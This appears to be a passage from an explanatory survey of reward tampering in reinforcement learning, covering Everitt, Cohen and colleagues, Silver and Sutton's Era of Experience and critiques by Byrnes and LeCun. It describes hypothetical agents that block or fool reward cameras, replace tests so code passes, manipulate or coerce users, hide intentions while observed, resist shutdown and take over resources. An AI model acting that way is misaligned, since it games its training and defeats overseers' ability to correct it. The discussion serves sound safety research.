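The last two agents use uninfluenceable learning. They can plan for corrections in advance, but they may also go too far in seeking information. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. The agent that treats corrections as evidence needs a model of how people's feedback relates to what they want, and if that model is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction. A counterfactual agent will ignore a correction that people would not have made under the default policy. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest combining the approaches. The agent would learn its goal in an uninfluenceable way but ignore the possibility that the learning process itself will change, so that people can replace the process if it causes trouble.

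These results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read the reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

Current-reward optimisation doesn't stop an agent from falsifying the inputs to its reward function. To address this, Everitt and colleagues discuss computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world, a remedy others proposed for the delusion box. The reward function must be able to interpret those beliefs, but retraining can change how the agent encodes them. One version of its model might represent 90% confidence that the drawer is open as (0.9, 0.1), and the next as (0.1, 0.9).

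They also point out that an agent loses information when it corrupts observations it needs. This gives a robot some reason to keep the camera clear if its policy and reward model share images. If the reward model had a separate camera, the robot would lose nothing by blocking it.

### Would an advanced agent take over its own reward?

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *AI Magazine* in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement-learning agent would probably intervene in how its reward is provided, with catastrophic results. Two of them explain the argument in "The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback", an article in *The Conversation*.

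"Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward" describes a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Two hypotheses fit the agent's experience equally well: the reward is the number on the box, or it is the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the paper, so the agent drops the first hypothesis and tries to control what the camera sees.

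An agent that plans further ahead has more reason to make the test. Suppose the test loses the agent 1 point, and the box usually shows 0.6, so that a paper with a 1 on it would gain 0.4 points a step if the second hypothesis is right. With T steps left, the test raises expected reward if the agent gives the second hypothesis a probability above 1/(0.4T). This threshold is 25% with 10 steps left and 0.025% with 10,000.

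According to the rest of the argument, the agent can always make a reward of 1 slightly more certain by using more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people. The conclusion is that if the agent can outcompete people for resources, it will eventually leave them too little energy to survive.

The most common reply is that training by reward doesn't necessarily produce an agent whose goal is reward. Reinforcing rewarded actions, as REINFORCE does, might produce a policy whose goal is an open drawer, or one with a collection of useful habits. Such an agent could understand that covering the camera would bring more reward and still not do it, just as a person can predict that a drug would feel wonderful and refuse it. Theorems that guarantee a reward-maximising policy typically assume that the agent tries every option, which real agents don't do.

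Defenders answer that an agent which keeps adjusting its idea of success to fit the rewards it observes will act like a reward maximiser, whatever its motives. This seems right if the agent makes such adjustments even when they lead to cheating, but whether it would do so is the point in dispute. A player who wants a high score but refuses to cheat behaves like a reward maximiser until a chance to cheat appears. This objection gives limited reassurance, since an agent with other goals might still want control of its reward to stop further training from changing those goals.

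The assumptions are easier to assess one at a time. The right-hand column compares them with current training loops for robots and game-playing agents.

| Assumption | Current loops |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from | The training algorithms don't. A policy built on a large language model might |
| It deliberately tests them when the expected gain is large enough | Mostly not met, since exploration is random or follows a bonus or a proposed task |
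| It has no strong built-in preference for the "box" hypothesis | Probably met, since a reward computed from video is the same for a real success and a convincing image of one |
| The test is cheap | Often met, since an arm can block a camera for a moment at little cost |
| The agent can gain enough power to secure its reward, and can outcompete people | Not met by an arm in a laboratory or an agent confined to a game |

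The first two matter most for reward specification, because without them the agent can find an exploit only by accident. Robots already find exploits that way, as the hand in front of the camera showed. If Cohen and colleagues are right, agents would also find exploits by working them out in advance, before ever trying them.

### Does the learner plan over its own future labels?

In most current loops, training gives the agent no credit for steering future labels, because each action is credited only with rewards from its own rollout. If a robot's clips lead people to label more leniently, the retrained reward model scores later rollouts, and the actions that caused the change get no extra credit for it. Even within a single rollout, a discount of 0.99 gives a reward 1,000 steps away a weight of only about 0.00004. The PEBBLE method recalculates old rewards with the new reward model, but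 it does this for all stored experience, regardless of which actions influenced the labels.

Such loops therefore resemble current-reward optimisation that ignores later changes, although nobody designed them to. The choice of algorithm can matter too. Q-learning values the next state by the best action available there, while a related algorithm, SARSA, uses the action the agent actually takes. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may therefore ignore later changes and that some versions of SARSA may take them into account. In a related study, *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt found that some standard agents ignored the possibility of a person overriding their actions.

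Q-learning does not prevent reward rigging, however, if the agent is rewarded according to whichever goal it ends up with. The agents in the career gridworld used Q-learning, had only 36 possible states and had no concept of parents. They still learned to avoid asking, because the question, the change of goal and the reward all fell within one episode of at most ten steps. An agent can learn to rig its reward without planning if a single return covers both the influence and its benefit.

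A designer could create this condition without noticing. In SIMA 2's loop, the task setter uses earlier scores to propose tasks that the agent can probably achieve. Scoring each task separately gives the agent no reason to fail on purpose. But if one return covered an afternoon of tasks, the agent might earn more in total by failing hard tasks early and receiving easier ones later. An agent scored by a person in real time has a similar opportunity, because its early behaviour can change how strictly that person judges the rest of the session.

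Loops can also drift without rewarding any individual act of influence. Majority voting, for example, drifts even though no answer gets credit for its effect on later votes. Short returns don't prevent this drift, and they don't stop a robot from blocking the camera within a rollout. Short returns also limit only what training reinforces, so a policy built on a large language model might still reason about its grader using what it learned before this training began.

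Armstrong and colleagues analyse an agent that learns its reward function and acts on it in one continuous history. An agent trained this way, with returns that include rewards far in the future, would lose the protection that separate rollouts now provide.

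## The Era of Experience proposal and its critics

David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025) that agents will learn mostly from their own interaction with the world and will come to exceed human abilities. They want these agents to learn in one continuous stream that can last for years. High-quality human data are running out, they write, and imitation can't produce new discoveries. Their example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for formal mathematics, which started with about 100,000 proofs by people and generated another hundred million by interacting with proof-checking software.

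A health assistant of this kind might track a user's sleep and activity for months and give advice whose benefits appear only much later. It would plan with a world model that predicts the effects of its actions, including the resulting reward.

### Rewards taken from the world

Silver and Sutton object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences. An agent trained on such ratings can't discover a strategy that the expert underrates. They want "grounded" rewards, which measure an action's actual consequences. People can still supply such rewards, for example by reporting how a cake tasted rather than judging its recipe. The clip comparisons that Christiano and colleagues used fall in between, because the raters saw what the robot had done, but only as much as the video showed.

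Most of the proposed signals are measurements, such as resting heart rate, exam results, carbon dioxide levels, the strength of a material or a company's profit. SIMA 2 implements part of the proposal by learning from its own play, but its reward is a model's rating of a video.

A grounded reward won't be too high just because an expert likes the idea behind an action. But it still comes from an instrument, which an agent that acts in the world may be able to affect. A grounded reward can therefore still fail the influence test.

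### Two levels of optimisation

Silver and Sutton accept that an agent with one fixed signal would not do whatever its user asks. They sketch a reward function that is a neural network, which takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a single number. If the user wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and if the user wants to learn Spanish, it might return exam results. They would then use the user's satisfaction to fine-tune the network.

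They describe this as bi-level optimisation. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of measured signals x₁, x₂ and so on:

r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

At the lower level, the agent looks for the policy π(w) that earns the most reward with the current weights w. At the upper level, the system looks for the weights that maximise F(π(w)), the user's feedback on that policy.

Suppose a fitness assistant can recommend one of two routines, with these invented results per day:

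| Routine | Steps, in thousands | Hours of sleep | Reward with weights 1 and 1 | Reward with weights 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime walks | 8 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Walks until late at night | 14 | 5 | 19 | 29 |

With equal weights, the assistant recommends the late walks. The tired user complains, and the upper level puts more weight on sleep. Once that weight is above 2, daytime walks receive more reward and the advice changes. The complaint adds information about what the user wants, and the agent can use that information in all its later learning without asking again. This is why Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human data to support a large amount of autonomous learning.

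Silver and Sutton also present an adaptable reward function as a safety benefit. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips uses up all the Earth's resources. They reply that signs of human concern could change the reward function long before then, much as people revise the goals they set for each other when they see someone gaming those goals. They add that experiments in the physical world take time, which may slow an AI's self-improvement.

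The Atari experiments give the argument some support, since persistent reward hacking appeared there only after labelling had stopped. But those agents could not have prevented a correction. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that there is no guarantee of perfect alignment, that agents working alone for long periods leave people fewer chances to intervene, and that an AI that has moved away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret.

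### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on how to give reinforcement-learning agents safe motivations, replied the same month in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that powerful future AI will probably be of this kind, but disputes that anyone knows how to make it follow human wishes or care about people.

He starts with specification gaming, also called reward hacking. For example, a program that earns reward when its code passes a set of tests can replace the tests with ones that always pass.

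The next problem Byrnes raises, goal misgeneralisation, concerns what the agent learns from its reward. An agent that plans ahead has to judge a plan before it receives any reward, so it uses its value function, a learned estimate of future reward. The estimate may be accurate in familiar situations but wrong in new ones, and an inventive agent will keep thinking of new ones. Byrnes gives the example of a person whose learned values lead them to refuse an addictive drug, even though it would strongly trigger the brain's reward. Some people with an addiction take medicine that blocks the drug's effect, which amounts to editing their own reward function. That is sensible for the person, but a programmer would find it hard to predict the goals of an agent that did the same.

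Mistakes in the value function are usually corrected when a bad plan brings a lower reward than expected and the agent updates its estimate. But this correction comes too late if the plan was to copy the agent to another computer or rewrite its reward function.

Engineers already deal with both problems by trial and error. They train an agent, look at what it does, and if they don't like the result, they switch it off, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this to work for quite a while and to yield impressive, profitable systems. He thinks it will fail once an agent is good enough at planning to treat its programmers' intervention as an obstacle to plan around, as a person packs a lunch if the cafeteria might be closed. The agent would then behave well under observation while it gathered resources and made itself hard to switch off. There might be warning signs, such as a clumsy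 attempt to hide something, but he expects developers to train those signs away and believe they had solved the problem.

Byrnes argues that people are mostly kind to each other because of innate social drives, and that language models are mostly kind because they learned to reproduce human text. An agent that gets nearly all its behaviour from reward has neither source. If it sees a man queue for ice cream, it learns where to get ice cream and how long that takes, but it doesn't start wanting to respect the queue. Byrnes concludes that it would cooperate only as long as this served its goals.

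Byrnes considers this almost certain for agents without some technique that nobody has invented yet. He limits the argument to systems in which reinforcement learning produces all or almost all of the behaviour. It is much weaker for SIMA 2 and most robot policies, which begin by imitating people.

### What user feedback changes

Byrnes then applies this to Silver and Sutton's examples. If a wearable tracker counts the steps, the fitness assistant can attach the tracker to a paint shaker. A more powerful assistant could force the user to exercise. An agent with five years to improve someone's Spanish could accumulate money around the world in case it was useful for hiring tutors, or it could bribe the examiner.

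Silver had anticipated part of this in a Google DeepMind podcast. He said that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would notice people's distress as the paperclips piled up and would switch to a different combination of signals. He added that he did not claim to have the answers and that the problem needed an enormous amount of research. Byrnes replies that if signs of distress are part of the reward, the agent can get more reward by forcing or altering people to show less distress.

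Byrnes has another objection to the two-level scheme, although he admits that he may have misunderstood the brief description. He imagines a user whose "good" and "bad" buttons train a small learner, inside the reward function, that sets the weights on perhaps 100 signals. He argues that choosing cleverly among the possible settings, which he calls "a 100-dimensional snake pit", doesn't help if every one of them leads a powerful agent to do something dangerous.

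An extension of the fitness example shows what he means. Suppose the paint shaker produces a record of 100,000 steps and 8 hours of sleep, and a sedative produces 8,000 steps and 16 hours of sleep. The shaker beats daytime walks if steps have any positive weight, and the sedative beats them if sleep does. Negative weights would reward moving and sleeping less, so no pair of weights makes daytime walks the best plan, however much feedback the user gives.

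Silver and Sutton's network could do more than add up signals, however. It could stop giving credit above 15,000 steps, or ignore steps that don't raise the heart rate. It also receives the agent's conversations with the user, so it could learn to give sedation a very low score. Byrnes expects agents to find a new way to game the reward after each such change, and an agent could certainly run the shaker more slowly. But his argument is a challenge to write down a reward function so that he can show how an agent would game it. This doesn't prove that every possible reward function fails, and he doesn't claim that it does.

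The agent's incentives also depend on which level it optimises. If it optimises only the current weighted signals and can foresee changes to the weights, it has a reason to avoid the user's corrections, like one of the gridworld agents of Everitt and colleagues. If its objective is the user's feedback, an interpretation that Silver and Sutton allow in a footnote, it has a reason to manipulate the user, the kind of influence described in the formal results of Armstrong and colleagues. An agent that ignored future changes to its reward would have neither incentive, but a designer would have to build it that way deliberately, because Silver and Sutton want agents that plan far ahead.

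Byrnes considers shorter-term goals as a remedy, such as improving someone's fitness over the next hour. An agent with such a goal has less reason to seize power, but it also loses the long-term planning that made the proposal attractive. He points out that Silver and Sutton see effective strategies that people don't understand as a benefit, while another group at Google DeepMind, which developed a training method called MONA, sees them as a danger. Byrnes considers MONA too limiting and agrees with Silver and Sutton that advanced AI will probably need long-term goals.

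### Could early feedback give the agent good values?

One commenter on Byrnes's post thought that human feedback would deal with most of his examples. Early in training, the agent would be too weak to force anyone to give it good ratings, and any attempt would get bad ratings. By the time it was strong enough, it would already have learned to dislike coercion. The commenter instead expected the agent to learn a complicated proxy for what people want, which would fit the training data but fail in very unfamiliar situations.

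Byrnes answered that a chess program learns early that losing its queen is bad, yet a strong program still discovers when to sacrifice it. In his view, a learning algorithm capable of running companies or doing original science must also be good at finding strategies that its early lessons discouraged. He also argued that nothing in the lives of people 100,000 years ago would have suggested ice cream or video games, but people eventually invented both, and both trigger the brain's innate rewards very effectively.

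The chess comparison is inconclusive because a chess program can try a queen sacrifice millions of times without consequence. An agent that dislikes coercion may never try it, and so never learn that it would be rewarded, just as the person in Byrnes's example never takes the drug. Byrnes acknowledges that experience does not correct the value function in two cases, when the agent avoids an action in this way and when an action is irreversible.

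Which of them is right may depend on how the agent plans. If it judges plans by learned values, what it learned early could continue to guide its choices. But Silver and Sutton's world model also predicts reward. An agent that chose plans by predicted reward could work out that manipulating the user would be rewarded, even if it had never tried manipulation and had learned to avoid it.

The commenter replied that ice cream and video games were still close enough to ordinary life for the human reward function to respond to them. The commenter was more worried about questions on which past rewards provide no guidance, such as what kinds of minds to create in the distant future. Byrnes said he was concentrating on the cruder danger of an agent that schemes and takes over by force, because the proposal did not rule out even that.

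### Would reward hacking hold back progress?

A second commenter suggested that companies might have to solve reward hacking before they could build anything very dangerous, because AI systems doing research would soon stop making progress if they produced impressive but useless papers, or code that passed its tests but did not work.

Byrnes thinks they could get around this with a button. The owner tells the agent to earn a billion dollars and presses the reward button only after checking that the money is in the bank. The owner can judge the result without understanding how the agent achieved it, just as people can tell that an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. This works only if the agent can learn from very rare rewards, which Byrnes considers a prerequisite for advanced AI in any case.

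He compares the arrangement to controlling someone by supplying an addictive drug. The arrangement works until the agent can take the button. He also thinks it would not produce reliable AI safety research, because the owner would press the button for any convincing argument, correct or not. The commenter disagreed, since in many fields it is much easier to check a solution than to find one. A bank balance is easy to check, but people can also be wrong about simple things, as they were about the robot hand that only seemed to hold an object.

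Others in the discussion asked when trial and error would stop working. If it lasts until AI systems can do reliable safety research, those systems could help with whatever comes next. If it fails very early, developers will have to fix the problem before they can go further. Failure between those points is dangerous, because AI could then speed up AI research but not yet make the results safe. Another commenter guessed that Silver would regard alignment as a normal engineering problem, with enough time to fix faults before agents could do catastrophic damage. Byrnes answered that nobody knows whether the problem has a solution, though he guesses that it does, partly because some very capable people also have good values.

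### LeCun's fixed cost

Byrnes had made a similar criticism two years earlier of a design that leaves no room for user feedback to rewrite the basic reward. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed it in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). His agent minimises a cost instead of maximising a reward, which is the same thing with the sign reversed. The cost of a state s has two parts:

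C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and measures the agent's immediate discomfort, for example from a low battery or too much force on a joint. The trainable critic learns to predict future intrinsic costs. If a fall costs 10 and a robot at the top of some stairs falls one time in five, the critic should learn to give that position a cost of about 2. The agent uses a world model to predict where its actions would lead and picks a sequence with a low total cost.

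LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable so that the agent can't drift into bad behaviour. Learning can't corrupt such a cost, whereas Silver and Sutton's reward network keeps changing in response to the user. But feedback can't repair a mistake in the intrinsic cost either. Like a frozen reward model, the intrinsic cost also depends on inputs that the agent may be able to falsify.

In his 2023 critique, Byrnes argued that LeCun's architecture might lead to controllable, kind AI, but only if someone solved the hard problem of specifying the intrinsic cost. LeCun offered only brief suggestions, and Byrnes thought an AI built on them would probably want to escape human control. The architecture's critic module adds the risk of goal misgeneralisation, because it is a learned estimate of the kind Byrnes describes in his reply to Silver and Sutton.

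One of LeCun's suggestions, however, is close to Byrnes's own research: social drives, such as enjoying human company and finding human pain unpleasant. Byrnes also thinks copying something like human social instincts might work, but he says nobody yet knows how the brain computes them. He suspects they respond to what a person is thinking as well as to what the person does. A reward calculated from heart rates and exam results would not respond to thoughts.

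### The two programmes in 2026

Silver left Google DeepMind to pursue his approach at a new company, Ineffable Intelligence. The company was formed in November 2025, and he became a director in January 2026, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind AI researcher David Silver leaves to found AI startup* (2026). Huang and Lin, investors in the London company, write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that it is building a "superlearner" meant to discover all its knowledge through its own experience, without pre-training on human data. Byrnes's argument about missing kindness applies most directly to this type of agent.

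To address safety, Silver proposes developing the technology inside simulations. In *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, an April 2026 WIRED article, he says researchers will be able to watch how an agent behaves towards others, including less intelligent ones. This would let them see harmful behaviour before it hurts anyone. But watching an agent doesn't determine what to reward it for, and Byrnes worries mainly about an agent that behaves well because someone is watching.

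The plan also conflicts with two points in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Silver and Sutton wrote that earlier agents had mastered simulations with clear rewards but had not extended that success to open-ended problems in the real world. They also wrote that slow physical experiments might limit the pace of self-improvement, whereas a simulation can run much faster than the real world.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the main aim of OpenAI agents being tested seemed to be learning how their scorer worked. This suggests that current agents can aim to learn how they are scored, but it does not show that training on rewards caused this aim, or that agents would interfere with their rewards during training.

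LeCun has also left his employer and founded a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, to develop world models. He calls his approach to safety "objective-driven" AI. The agent would search for plans that complete its task and satisfy hard-wired guardrails, such as a limit on how fast a robot arm may move near people. A speed limit is easy to write down and measure, but a guardrail against deceiving or harming people would need a definition of deception or harm that still held when a capable planner searched for ways around it.
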